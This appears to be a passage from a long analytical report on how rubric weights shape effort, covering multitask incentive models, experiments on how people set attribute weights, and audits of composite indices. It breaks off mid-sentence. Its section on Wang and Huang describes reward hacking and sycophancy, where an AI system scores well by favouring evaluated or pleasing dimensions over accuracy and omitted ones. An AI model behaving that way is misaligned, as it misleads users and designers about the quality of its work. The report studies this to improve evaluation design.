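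Favouring the easy task is a distortion if the weights misstate value. If critical output is really worth 12 times as much as easy output, the critical task should get 90% of the effort. Favouring the easy task is also a distortion if easy output cannot compensate for too little critical output. Suppose the work is worthless unless critical output reaches 0.2. With a weight of 3, the agent produces only 0.15, so its work earns the highest possible score but is worthless. A weight of 5⅓ would shift just enough effort to the critical task to reach 0.2.

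Several easy criteria draw away more effort than one does. Suppose that, in the fever rubric, effort on the referral is a quarter as productive as effort on each easy criterion. The referral would then get only 6% of the effort, although it has a third of the nominal weight. Its weight would have to rise from 10 to 40 for it to get half.

These figures depend on the square-root curve. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) analyses people who adjust their features, such as the entries in an application, to satisfy an automated classifier. They put effort into only one feature when the cost of effort is linear, but spread it across every feature that contributes to the result when the cost rises more steeply. If output in the two-task example were ae instead of a√e, the easy task would get all the effort until the critical task's weight passed 4, and the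 critical task would get all of it after that. With an intermediate curve, ae^0.8, the critical task would get 19% of the effort at a weight of 3.

### Wang and Huang's distortion index

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the multitask model to reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score without achieving what its designer wanted. They assume that quality has several dimensions, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that the system's behaviour responds to the evaluation, and that the system has limited resources.

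Each dimension has a true weight w, its value to the designer, and each evaluated dimension also has a reward weight r. The system behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum, with weight λr + (1 − λ)w on each evaluated dimension and (1 − λ)w on each of the others. The number λ, between 0 and 1, describes how far behaviour is driven by the evaluation rather than by aims the system already shares with the designer. Wang and Huang call these weights effective weights, but they are unrelated to shares of variance, so "behavioural weights" is a less confusing name.

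The distortion index of a dimension is its behavioural weight divided by its true weight. The index is 1 − λ for every dimension that the evaluation omits and higher for every dimension that it includes. Wang and Huang's main result is that omitted dimensions get less effort than they would under the true weights, unless they would have got none anyway.

This result holds even if some dimensions are harder than others. At the best division of effort, a little more effort adds the same value on every dimension that receives any. When the behavioural weights replace the true weights, a dimension therefore gains effort if its index is above a certain cut-off and loses effort if it is below. Because total effort is fixed, the indices cannot all lie on the same side of the cut-off, so the dimension with the lowest index must lose effort and the one with the highest must gain it.

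Wang and Huang's Corollary 1 contains stronger claims about dimensions that are equally easy to improve, and some of them are false. Under part (a), a dimension with a higher index gets more effort than one with a lower index. But effort follows the behavioural weight, which is the index multiplied by the true weight. If two dimensions have true weights of 1 and 3 and indices of 1.2 and 0.8, their behavioural weights are 1.2 and 2.4. With √e output, the second gets four times as much effort as the first, despite its lower index. Part (a) is true only if the true weights are equal, a condition used in the proof but missing from the corollary.

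Contrary to part (b), a dimension does not always get too much effort when its reward weight exceeds its true weight (equivalently, when its index is above 1). This holds even when the true weights are equal. Take three dimensions with true weights of 1 and √e output, and let λ be 0.5. The first has a reward weight of 1.2, the second has 10, and the evaluation omits the third. Their indices are 1.1, 5.5 and 0.5, and effort is proportional to the squares, 1.21, 30.25 and 0.25. The first dimension gets about 4% of the effort, rather than the one-third it would get under the true weights, because the second dimension's reward weight is so much higher.

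The reverse claim, part (c), fails for the same reason. If the reward weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the indices become 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. The first dimension gets 57% of the effort, even though its reward weight is below its true weight. The cut-off between gaining and losing effort is 3.25 in the first case and 0.69 in the second, so comparing an index with 1 doesn't show which way effort will move.

The order of the indices is still useful because, with √e output, it ranks dimensions by the proportion of effort they gain or lose compared with the true weights, even if the true weights and productivities differ. Wang and Huang's explanation of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, relies only on this ranking. If human raters reward pleasing answers more than the designer would want, and accuracy less, user satisfaction has a higher index than accuracy.

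The index doesn't include difficulty. In the two-task example, correct weights give both tasks the same index, although the critical one gets only 36% of the effort. The index also requires the true weights, which Wang and Huang propose to estimate from experts or user studies. A designer with reliable estimates could use them directly as the rubric's weights.

Wang and Huang also argue that distortion grows without bound as AI systems get more tools. Each pair of interacting tools adds a dimension of quality, so 20 tools could create at least 210 dimensions, more than evaluators can keep up with. But the model doesn't imply that lower coverage always does more harm. Suppose all the true weights are equal, λ is 0.5 and the evaluation covers one dimension with the correct weight. With two dimensions and an output of √e, the covered one gets 80% of the effort instead of 50%, and true value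 is 5% below its maximum. With 100 dimensions, the covered one gets 4% instead of 1%, and true value is only 0.5% below its maximum. The other 99 dimensions all have the same index, so the system still divides effort among them in the right proportions.

### Changing the rewards

Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that a principal can encourage a task by rewarding it or by reducing the rewards for tasks that compete with it. When effort is fixed, raising the critical task's weight from 3 to 6 has the same effect as halving the easy task's weight. Weakening all the rewards together can help with human employees, but it makes no difference in GRPO training if the rubric score is the only reward, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which restores the scale.

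Choosing the right weight requires knowing how hard each task is for the agent. In the example where critical output must reach 0.2, a weight of 5⅓ is enough if productivity is 0.25, but the weight must be 7.7 if productivity is really 0.23.

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, study what happens when only the agent knows which of two tasks they find easier. They prove that if the principal announces fixed weights, no choice of weights gets both types of agent to work on both tasks. Letting the agent choose among several payment schemes doesn't solve this either.

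The US News law school rankings used a published weighted sum that gave 40% to perceived quality, 25% to selectivity, 20% to graduates' job placement and 15% to faculty resources. Some schools gamed the rankings by cutting the number of full-time students to raise median entrance scores, and some did so by creating make-work jobs for their own graduates.

Their remedy is to choose randomly between two sets of weights and keep the agent uncertain about which will apply. A risk-averse agent then balances the tasks as insurance, much as students cover the whole syllabus when they don't know the exam questions. This is worthwhile only if the agent is risk-averse enough and the principal values balance enough. Training that maximises the average reward involves no risk aversion, so under a weighted sum, random weights would create roughly the same incentive as fixed weights set to their averages.

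Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) prove in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* that if any reasonable scoring rule can induce a given pattern of effort, a weighted sum can too. Here, a reasonable rule is roughly one that never lowers the score when the measured features improve. Their model assumes that the designer knows how the agent's effort turns into results, so gates may still have a role when the designer doesn't know this.

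The conclusion changes when the agent has private information. MacDonald and Marx (2001), in *Adverse specialization*, study an agent for whom the tasks are substitutes and a principal for whom they are complements. They find that the agent should earn large rewards only by succeeding at several tasks, which makes the tasks complements for the agent too. This supports the principle behind a gate, although their payment scheme is more complicated.

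*Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) compares two simple scoring rules intended partly for classrooms. One adds up separate scores and caps the total, and the other gives full marks above a threshold and nothing below it. Which rule is better depends on the case, but the better one always comes within a constant factor of the best possible rule.

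### Measuring better and separating the tasks

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the case for rewarding any activity weakens when competing activities are difficult to measure, so measuring a hard task better also makes it safer to reward the easy ones. The same applies when a rubric's judge makes errors. Suppose the gap between the judge's scores for success and failure, which Fan and colleagues call reward gain, is 0.9 for the easy task but only 0.4 for the critical one. In the two-task example, the critical task's share of effort then falls from 36% to 10%. Making the two gaps equal would restore the 36% share without changing the nominal weights.

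Another option is to split the tasks between workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the principal should assign the tasks that are easiest to measure to one worker and the rest to another, even if the two workers are identical. The first can then have strong rewards without neglecting anything important. They acknowledge that some tasks can't be separated this way, since a production worker can always trade care for speed.

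*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) analyses a similar problem for language models, in which a designer gives copies of a model different reward functions, for example through their prompts, and combines the outputs. The paper proves that this can produce results that no single reward function could elicit from one copy, but only under certain conditions. One way is to combine outputs that each cover a few characteristics into one that covers more. The paper illustrates this with GPT models that compiled lists of references on different topics. For the fever question, one copy could decide how urgently the baby needs care while another wrote the advice on fluids and temperature. The parent would benefit only if the combined answer kept the referral prominent.

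### Assumptions that need evidence

The predicted loss of effort depends on whether the tasks compete. If careful reasoning improves both the referral and the explanation, rewarding one can help the other. Wang and Huang accept that such links reduce the distortion, and Holmstrom and Milgrom note that their simplest model excludes them. An answer can also include both a referral and advice on fluids, but the two still compete for the reader's attention, as the physicians recognised in their criterion for the real fever case.

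The effect varies even among people doing the kind of work the theory describes. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues ran a field experiment in Chinese factories in which workers received incentives for quantity but not quality. They hired inspectors to check quality without telling the workers. Workers traded quality for quantity, but the effect was statistically significant only among those whose base pay was a flat rate, not among those already on piece rates. One possible reason is that piece rates had pushed workers towards quantity before the experiment.

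Wang and Huang had not yet tested their predictions. They proposed experiments that would vary a model's reward weights, tools and computing budget, and measure quality on dimensions the evaluation does not cover.

The curves in these examples may also understate how badly a rarely met criterion fares in training. With √e output, the first bit of effort on a neglected task is extremely productive, so every task with a positive weight gets some effort. GRPO does not guarantee this. A model that almost never refers the parent to emergency care may not learn to, even if the weights are right and referring would not make the rest of the answer worse.

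## Experiments on how people set weights

In the effort models, a designer who knows what each criterion is worth can write down the right weights. Psychologists and decision analysts have tested since the 1970s whether people can do that. Participants usually weight the attributes of a flat, a car or a job. The researchers then change something that should or should not affect the weights, and compare the answers.

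### Why weights should grow with the range

Evaluators often rescale scores before adding them, so that the worst option under comparison gets 0 on each criterion and the best gets 1. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, calls this a local scale. Suppose an evaluation combines an easy test, on which all systems score between 95% and 98%, with a hard one, on which they score between 10% and 70%. After rescaling, the step from 0 to 1 covers 3 percentage points on the easy test and 60 on the hard one. If a percentage point is worth the same on both, the hard test needs 20 times the weight. In general,

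weight of criterion j = mⱼrⱼ / (m₁r₁ + … + mₖrₖ)

where r is the distance between the worst and best realistic levels and m is the worth of one point. Decision analysts call this the range principle. It gives the easy test 3/63 of the weight, or about 5%. If a point on the easy test were worth ten times as much as a point on the hard one, the easy test should get a third.

On rescaled scores, equal weights would give a system as much credit for going from 95% to 98% on the easy test as for going from 10% to 70% on the hard one. Raw percentages avoid this because a three-point lead counts as only three points. The adjusted weights are suitable only for rescaled scores, because applying them to raw percentages would count the range twice.

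### How far people adjust

Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the ranges and found that people changed their weights less than the principle requires. This happened both when participants stated ratios of importance directly and when the researchers inferred the weights by regression, although the shortfall was smaller with regression. Their range sensitivity index measures the adjustment using the odds of a weight, w/(1 − w):

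index = (new odds − old odds) / (ideal odds − old odds)

An index of 0 means the person did not change the weight, and 1 means the person changed it by the right amount. In Monat's table of earlier results, the values for von Nitzsch and Weber range from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. A 2005 study by Gedenk and Sattler has the same mean, with values from 0.07 to 0.73.

How researchers ask people for weights greatly affects how much those weights respond to a criterion's range. In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, Fischer (1995) tested three methods in two experiments. Direct ratings of importance hardly responded to the range, with an index of 0.12 according to Monat. Swing weights, for which people judge how much it matters to move a criterion from its worst to its best level, reached 0.62. Trade-off weights, for which people adjust one option until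 it is as good as another, reached 0.63 to 0.78.

To see what these values imply, suppose a designer gave each test half the weight when systems scored between 10% and 70% on both. The systems then improve on one test until they all score between 95% and 98%. The table shows the weight the designer would now give the easy test, assuming the index stays the same despite such a large change in range.

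| Size of the adjustment | Index | New weight of the easy test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% |
| Direct ratings | 0.12 | 47% |
| Mean of two studies | 0.34 | 40% |
| Swing weights | 0.62 | 29% |
| Trade-off weights, highest value | 0.78 | 21% |
| Full adjustment | 1 | 5% |

Even with the best result in the table, the easy test gets about four times the weight it should have. The error favours any criterion with a narrow range of scores. This includes easy criteria when they are saturated, but it would also include a critical test on which every system scored between 0% and 3%.

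Some results in Monat's table are less clear-cut. Goldstein (1990) found that students judging flats adjusted their weights when the range of rents changed, but didn't calculate an index. Beattie and Baron (1991) found no sensitivity to range in five of their six experiments. The exception used invented scales for leadership and interpersonal skills, which participants couldn't relate to anything they knew. People may therefore judge familiar attributes against their own idea of a normal range and ignore the range they are shown.

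### Splitting a category and evening out the weights

Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight three objectives, described by three to six attributes in total. People gave significantly more weight to the objectives described in more detail. This splitting bias appeared with several weighting techniques, though it was somewhat weaker when the researchers derived the weights from judgements of whole options. Weber and his co-authors think attributes come to mind more easily when they are spelled out.

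Professionals show the bias too. In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, Jacobi and Hobbs (2007) had employees of an electric utility weight environmental and economic attributes of plans for expanding the power system, once with a plain list and once with a hierarchy of categories. The results fitted a model in which people start by dividing the weight equally and then adjust too little.

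To apply the model to the fever rubric, suppose a doctor thinks the referral deserves 60% of the weight but adjusts only halfway there from an equal division. With five criteria, the doctor starts at 20% and stops at 40%. If someone splits the four easy criteria into eight, the doctor starts at 11% and stops at 36%. If the doctor first divides the weight between two categories, urgency and other advice, the starting weight is 50% and the final weight is 55%.

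In *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) object that earlier researchers drew conclusions about individuals from the average weights of large groups. Such averages tend towards equal weights and may not describe anyone in the group. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* reports an experiment in which dividing an attribute could raise or lower its weight. The paper's explanation is that people's numbers mainly reflect a ranking, and only partly how strongly they prefer one attribute to another.

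This can produce splitting bias through arithmetic alone. Suppose the doctor gives the referral 100 points and general advice 80, so the referral has 56% of the weight. If someone splits the advice into two items and the doctor gives them 80 and 50, the referral's weight drops to 43%, although the doctor still ranks it first and gives it 100 points.

People also tend to give different attributes similar weights, a tendency researchers call equalizing bias. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2021), in *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making*, tested five weighting methods on 146 university students choosing a form of public transport. The bias was weaker with the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare every pair of attributes, and with the best-worst method, in which they compare each attribute with the most and least important ones. It was stronger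 when students divided a fixed number of points among the attributes, used swing weights, or used SMART, which starts from the least important attribute. Arranging the attributes in a hierarchy reduced the bias with all five methods. A rubric designer can do something similar by fixing each category's share of the weight before anyone writes the items.

### How the starting number affects the weights

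In SMART, a person gives the least important attribute 10 points and works upwards, whereas in swing weighting they give the most valuable improvement 100 points and work downwards. The two methods produce different weights because people tend to stay too close to the number they start from, which is called anchoring bias.

Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2022), in *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation*, compared the methods with 146 students in Tehran, again using a choice of transport. Among the 108 who named the same most and least important attributes under both methods, the most important attribute received an average weight of 0.42 with SMART and 0.36 with swing weighting. The least important received 0.07 with SMART and 0.13 with swing weighting, where starting at 100 had kept the lower scores too high.

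Nobody knows the true weights in a choice like this, so the gap between the two methods doesn't show which is closer. Rezaei (2020), in *Anchoring bias in eliciting attribute weights and values in multi-attribute decision-making*, avoided this problem by giving students an estimation task with known answers. With both methods, the students underestimated the large quantities and overestimated the small ones. If the same bias affects weights, a critical criterion would get too little weight from either starting point.

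Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997), in *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, found further signs that people pick from a few convenient numbers. In their online experiment, 407 people, mostly students, compared jobs of their own choosing. With swing weighting, 62% used only multiples of ten. Only 4% went above 100 with SMART, and only 2% went below 10 with swing weighting, although the methods allowed such numbers.

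The same experiment included two versions of the analytic hierarchy process that attached different numbers to the same phrases. "Strongly more important" counted as a ratio of 5 in one version and 2.33 in the other. Participants chose each phrase about equally often in both, so the numbers behind the phrases largely determined the weights. The average ratio between the two most important attributes was about 3.8 in one version and 2.3 in the other. Showing people the attributes' ranges made no difference, but they had already seen the ranges while rating the jobs.

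People's habit of keeping weights between 10 and 100 limits how well a weight can protect a critical criterion. If no weight is more than ten times another, a yes/no criterion can outweigh all the others combined only if there are at most nine others. With nine, they must all have nearly the lowest weight. HealthBench averages about ten criteria per conversation and allows weights of up to 10 points, so many of its rubrics are close to this limit or beyond it.

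### Swing and trade-off weights

To set swing weights for the fever rubric, a doctor imagines a reply that fails all five criteria and chooses which failure to fix first. The doctor would presumably choose the missing referral, which then gets 100 points. The doctor next chooses the second most valuable improvement, rates it relative to the 100, and does the same for the remaining criteria. Each criterion's weight is its points divided by the total.

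Suppose the doctor gives 25 points to explaining how to take a temperature, 20 to fluids, 15 to calm language and 10 to common causes. The referral then has 100 of 170 points, or 59%, so the easy criteria together cannot outweigh it in a single answer. A doctor who stays close to the starting number might instead give the easy criteria 80, 70, 60 and 50. The referral would then have 28% of the points, less than the third it has in the original rubric.

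To compare systems on a local scale, the doctor should instead consider realistic pass rates. Suppose the systems explain temperature-taking in 95% to 98% of replies and refer the parent in 10% to 70%. If meeting those criteria is worth 5 and 10 points, as in the original rubric, going from the lowest pass rate to the highest is worth 5 × 0.03 = 0.15 points for temperature-taking and 10 × 0.6 = 6 points for the referral. So if the referral gets 100 points, temperature-taking should get 2.5. Few people would go that low, judging by the 2% of Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's participants who went below 10. Swing weighting makes people think about ranges, but its starting number discourages them from giving the very small weights that narrow ranges require. It also doesn't remove equalizing or splitting bias.

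The trade-off method replaces ratings with a choice between two imaginary options, much as Munda and Nardo recommend. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, applied it to flats with rents of €600 to €1,500 and commutes of 5 to 15 km. Someone who cares most about rent compares a flat that has the highest rent and the shortest commute with one that has the longest commute. They lower the second flat's rent from €1,500 until the two seem equally good. If they stop at €1,140, they have cut the rent by €360 out of a possible €900. The commute then has 0.4 times the weight of the rent, provided every euro saved is worth the same. They repeat this for each remaining attribute.

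In the fever example, the doctor could compare two systems. One always explains how to take a temperature but never refers the parent, while the other never explains it but sometimes refers. Both fail every other criterion. If the doctor finds them equally good when the second refers in 4% of replies, temperature-taking has 0.04 times the weight of the referral, a ratio of 25 to 1. People seldom give ratios this large when they rate importance in points.

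The trade-off method is demanding. Of 373 people who gave trade-off answers in Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's experiment, 35 gave at least one attribute no weight by treating its best and worst levels as equally good. Another 36 made every attribute equally important. Answers also contradicted one another more as the number of attributes grew. On a scale from 0 (perfectly consistent) to 1, average inconsistency rose from 0.15 with three attributes to 0.29 with five.

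Trade-off answers also depend on which attribute people adjust. Sun and her co-authors recruited participants online in six European countries and analysed the answers of 336. When people adjusted the most important attribute, it received an average weight of 0.592, and the middle one received 0.272. When they matched the other attributes against the least important one, the averages were 0.553 and 0.331. The researchers' explanation is that people start from the worst level and stop adjusting too soon. The average shifts are modest, but one participant's weight for the middle attribute differed by 0.66 between the two procedures.

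### The best-worst method

Jafar Rezaei designed the best-worst method to use two opposite starting points. In *Best-Worst Method*, Rezaei (2026) explains that the person setting the weights first names the most and least important criteria. The person then compares the most important criterion with each of the others, and each of the others with the least important one, on a scale from 1 (equal importance) to 9 (extreme importance). A program finds the weights that minimise the largest mismatch between their ratios and these answers.

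With five criteria, the doctor makes seven comparisons instead of the ten needed to compare every pair. Suppose the doctor rates the referral as 8 times as important as either listing causes or using calm language, and 4 times as important as each of the other two criteria. If the remaining comparisons agree with these, the weights are in the ratio 8 : 2 : 2 : 1 : 1, and the referral gets 57% of the total weight.

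In their anchoring study, Rezaei and colleagues compared the three methods using the 84 students who named the same most and least important attributes each time.

| Average weight | Best-worst | SMART | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important attribute | 0.555 | 0.425 | 0.367 |
| Second | 0.240 | 0.304 | 0.292 |
| Third | 0.144 | 0.207 | 0.222 |
| Least important attribute | 0.061 | 0.065 | 0.119 |

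They interpret the wider spread as a sign of less bias, because anchoring should make the weights too similar under SMART and swing weighting. But the scale from 1 to 9 could have widened the spread, as it did in Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's comparison of two scales. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen also cite an earlier experiment in which the version with smaller ratios was more accurate. Rezaei replies that alternative scales have not proved systematically better in typical applications. Without true weights, we cannot tell from the students' answers whether 0.555 is less biased than 0.367 or only larger.

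The questions are about importance and don't mention ranges, so the method doesn't directly correct range insensitivity. The scale also limits how much weight one criterion can get. If a criterion is rated 9 times as important as each of the others, it gets more than half the weight only when there are at most eight others. In a rubric with 32 items, it would get 9/40 of the weight, or 22.5%. Rezaei acknowledges that a bounded scale can compress very strong preferences.

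Liang, Brunelli and Rezaei (2022) took the ranges into account again by combining the best-worst and trade-off methods. A person makes trade-offs against both the most and the least important attribute, and an optimisation finds the weights that fit both sets of answers. In the experiment with flats, this gave the most important attribute an average weight of 0.581, between the 0.592 and 0.553 from the two sets separately. Sun and colleagues conclude that the combination reduces anchoring. But they calculated the combined weights from the same answers, so a result in between was expected and doesn't show that the weights are closer to people's real preferences.

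### The case for fixed scales

Monat argues that people are bad at adjusting weights to ranges and shouldn't have to. On what he calls a global scale, the evaluator sets the end points in advance, based on what counts as terrible and excellent in general rather than on the options being compared. The weights can then stay the same when the options change.

He illustrates the problem with three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100, for a buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. On a local scale from 0 to 10, the cheapest car scores 7.0 and the most expensive, which is best on everything else, scores 3.0. If the buyer adjusts the weights with an index of 0.62, the cheapest still wins by 5.07 to 4.94. But if the buyer scores $20,000 as 0 and $12,000 as 10, all three prices score about 5, and the most expensive car wins.

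Monat tested this on 42 students and staff at a US university, using similar cars priced $100 apart. With global scales, everyone ranked the three cars in the order he considered correct. With swing weights and local scales, 41 of the 42 still chose the best car, but 6 put the worst car second because it was $100 cheaper. In a similar experiment with televisions, 23% made the corresponding choice. A third experiment, with guitars, showed little difference. The participants whose car rankings changed had given price a median swing weight of 0.33, against 0.11 for the rest, so they had not lowered the weight enough to reflect a price range of only $200.

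He chose the products to expose the weakness of local scales, and the ranking he treated as correct assumes that $100 matters less than small differences in quality. Global scales also depend on judgement. Participants' idea of a terrible price for a family car ranged from $22,000 to $60,000. A wider scale makes each dollar count for less, so evaluators still need to choose the end points and the weights together.

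For test scores, the simplest fixed scale runs from 0% to 100%. With equal weights, going from 95% to 98% on the easy test adds 1.5 points to the total, and going from 10% to 70% on the hard one adds 30. This keeps tiny differences on a saturated test from deciding a ranking.

### From students to rubric writers

Most of these participants were students choosing jobs, flats or transport for themselves, whereas rubric writers are often specialists who judge what other people need. Expertise may help. Rezaei and colleagues list several studies in which knowledgeable people were less prone to anchoring, but warn that such remedies don't work reliably everywhere. The utility employees still showed splitting bias in their own field. None of these experiments tested weights written by language models.

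Splitting bias seems the most likely to carry over, because rubrics often contain long lists of items and the number of items per category varies. The car accident rubric puts twice as much weight on possible causes as on recognising the emergency, which is the pattern this bias would produce. But nobody varied the number of items in that rubric, so the weights might also reflect what the physicians intended.

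Range insensitivity applies less directly to yes/no criteria, which always run from "not met" to "met". It can still affect a rubric when someone makes a criterion stricter, for example by no longer accepting a vague suggestion to see a doctor. The criterion's weight should then increase, but people who treat weights as general statements of importance would probably leave it unchanged.

The biases often did not change the participants' decisions. In Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's experiment, all the methods ranked the same job first for 69% of people. Differences in weights could matter more in training, even between sets that both give the referral the largest weight. In the square-root model of effort, with the referral a quarter as productive as each easy criterion, swing weights of 100, 25, 20, 15 and 10 would direct 32% of the effort to the referral. Weights of 100, 80, 70, 60 and 50 would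 direct only 3% to it.

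## Statistical audits of published indices and benchmarks

A ranking depends on the scores as well as the weights, so statisticians can audit a published index by comparing each variable's nominal weight with its actual influence on the totals. They have done this for several country and university rankings, and AI researchers now run similar checks on benchmarks.

### Measuring influence with the correlation ratio

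Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, measure influence with the correlation ratio, which the statistician Karl Pearson introduced in 1905:

correlation ratio = variance of the expected total given the variable / variance of the total

An auditor estimates the correlation ratio for one variable in a country index by plotting each country's total against its score on that variable and fitting a smooth curve through the points. The ratio is the variance of the curve's heights divided by the variance of the totals. If the curve is a straight line, the ratio equals the squared correlation between the variable and the total. A ratio of 0.84 for income means that the variance of the totals among countries with the same income would be, on average, 84% smaller than the variance among all countries.

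Effective weights split the variance into shares that add up to 100%. Correlation ratios can add up to more because when variables rise and fall together, the variation they share is counted for each of them. Paruolo and colleagues prefer correlation ratios because an effective weight can be negative, which makes no sense as a share, and captures only linear relationships.

The minus sign can be useful, though, because it shows that answers meeting a criterion tend to score lower. In the version of the fever rubric where the 2% of answers with a referral are short and meet few easy criteria, the referral has an effective weight of about −2%. Its correlation ratio of about 0.3% shows only that it has little influence, so an auditor who uses the ratio should also check which way the curve slopes.

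Paruolo and colleagues illustrate the effect of variances and correlations with a dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. If the three are uncorrelated and publications have seven times the variance of each of the others, publications have a correlation ratio of 0.78 and the others have 0.11 each. (The paper prints 0.016 for the others, but its own formula gives 1/9.) The dean could rescale the scores to equal variance, but if teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, their ratios would then be 0.66 each and the ratio for publications would be 0.23.

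### Six published indices

The same paper audits six indices. It divides each variable's nominal weight and correlation ratio by those of the variable with the largest nominal weight. It then measures the gap between declared and actual influence as the largest difference between any variable's two fractions.

| Index | Variable with the largest gap | Relative weight | Relative influence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
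| Human Development Index, 2010 | Life expectancy | 1 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Index of African Governance | Human development | 1 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Shanghai university ranking, 2008 | Performance per staff member | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| *Times Higher Education Supplement* university ranking, 2008 | Employers' opinions | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Human Development Index, 2009 | School enrolment | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
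| Sustainable Society Index | "Sustainable world" | 1 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

In the 2009 Human Development Index, life expectancy and income each had a third of the weight, adult literacy had two ninths and school enrolment had one ninth. Their correlation ratios with the index were nearly equal, at 0.80, 0.84, 0.78 and 0.81 respectively. Enrolment had almost as much influence as income with only a third of income's weight, because countries that do well on one of these variables usually do well on the others.

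The Sustainable Society Index, by contrast, gave "sustainable use of resources" and "sustainable world" the same weight, 2/7 each, but their correlation ratios were 0.64 and 0.06. Some parts of the index had strongly negative correlations with each other, down to −0.62, so losses on one part tended to offset gains on another in the total.

The 2010 Human Development Index was well balanced because its three parts had similar variances and correlations, not because of its new geometric mean. The parts still had similar influence when Paruolo and colleagues recalculated the index as a weighted sum.

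Unequal weights can produce a gap even when the variables are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The correlation ratio then grows with the square of the weight, so a variable with half the yardstick's weight has a quarter of its influence, which gives a gap of 0.25. This effect can't explain the gaps in the table, where the variables either have the same weight as the yardstick or have more influence than their weight implies. The gaps also depend on how smooth a curve the auditor fits. Across the range of smoothness the researchers tried, the gap was between 0.26 and 0.50 for the Shanghai ranking and between 0.29 and 0.55 for the other university ranking, so it is unclear which is closer to its declared weights.

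### When no weights give the declared importance

Correlations between variables can make it impossible for a designer to close such a gap by changing the weights. For example, two variables, A and B, might have equal variances and a correlation of 0.8. If A gets all the weight, its correlation ratio is 1, while B still has a ratio of 0.8², or 0.64, because it moves with A. With non-negative weights, B can't have less than 64% of A's influence. To reduce B's influence to a third of A's, the designer would need weights of 1.71 for A and −0.71 for B, so anyone who improved only on B would lose points.

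Paruolo and colleagues show that, if relationships are linear, only one set of weights adding up to 1 produces the desired ratios of influence, and they derive it for any number of variables. If any of those weights is negative, no set of non-negative weights can produce the desired ratios. They tested the five indices in the table other than the 2010 Human Development Index, and all but the Sustainable Society Index needed negative weights. For that index, weights of 0.16 for "sustainable use of resources", 0.41 for "sustainable world" and 0.07 to 0.19 for the other three parts would have produced the declared importance.

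Strong positive correlations also make the failure less serious. When every variable ranks countries in much the same order, the researchers consider the weights little more than cosmetic. The failure is more serious when a critical criterion has a weak or negative correlation with the easy ones, because a good total is then little evidence of a good score on that criterion.

Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017), in *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, provide tools for telling these cases apart. They estimate each variable's correlation ratio with a confidence interval, then split the ratio into a part that the variable contributes by itself and a part due to its correlations with other variables. To find the variable's own part, they predict its scores from all the other variables and measure how closely the total follows the remainder. If nearly all of a variable's influence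 comes from correlations, changing its weight will make little difference. They then use a search program to look for the weights that bring each variable's share of influence closest to its declared share.

They applied the tools to the Resource Governance Index, which rates how transparently 58 countries manage oil, gas and mining. Reporting practices had 40% of the weight and three other components had 20% each. But reporting had only 30% of the influence, barely more than the 28% for safeguards. For influence to match the declared weights, reporting would need a weight of 1.30 and safeguards −0.46. When weights were restricted to non-negative values, the program put almost all the weight on reporting, but its influence still reached only 37%.

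The Good Country Index, which rates what 125 countries contribute to the rest of the world, gave its seven components equal weight. Peace and security had 1.7% of the influence instead of 14.3%, because countries that did well on it tended to do worse on the other six. The program could raise this to 14.3% only by using a negative weight, which would almost certainly mean that countries with better records on peace scored lower.

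Becker and colleagues see such negative correlations as a sign of a conceptual problem. They cite the Sustainable Society Index, for which an earlier review concluded that the conflicting indicators should be shown side by side rather than combined into one total.

Reweighting works better when the correlations are weak. The Water Retention Index, which covers 4,789 river basins in Europe, gave five variables equal weight, but slope had 31% of the influence and groundwater 10%. Adjusted weights, ranging from 0.10 to 0.29, gave each variable exactly 20% of the influence.

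### An audit step by step

An auditor of an AI evaluation needs each system's score on every criterion, not only the totals. Suppose four systems have the scores below on a critical criterion and an easy one, and the benchmark gives the critical one a weight of 0.3.

| System | Critical score | Easy score | Total with critical weight 0.3 | Total with critical weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.785 | 0.675 |
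| Y | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.740 | 0.700 |
| Z | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.640 | 0.600 |
| V | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.535 | 0.525 |

The auditor first computes each dimension's effective weight, which is its share of the variance in the total scores. The critical dimension has a nominal weight of 0.3 but an effective weight of −4%, and the easy dimension has an effective weight of 104%. The ranking therefore reflects the easy dimension almost entirely, and the system with the worst critical score comes first.

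Next, the auditor varies the weights to see which parts of the ranking change. Y beats Z and V under any positive weights, because it scores higher on both dimensions. The order of X and Y depends on the weights. X leads by 0.15 on the easy dimension and Y leads by 0.20 on the critical one, so their totals are equal when

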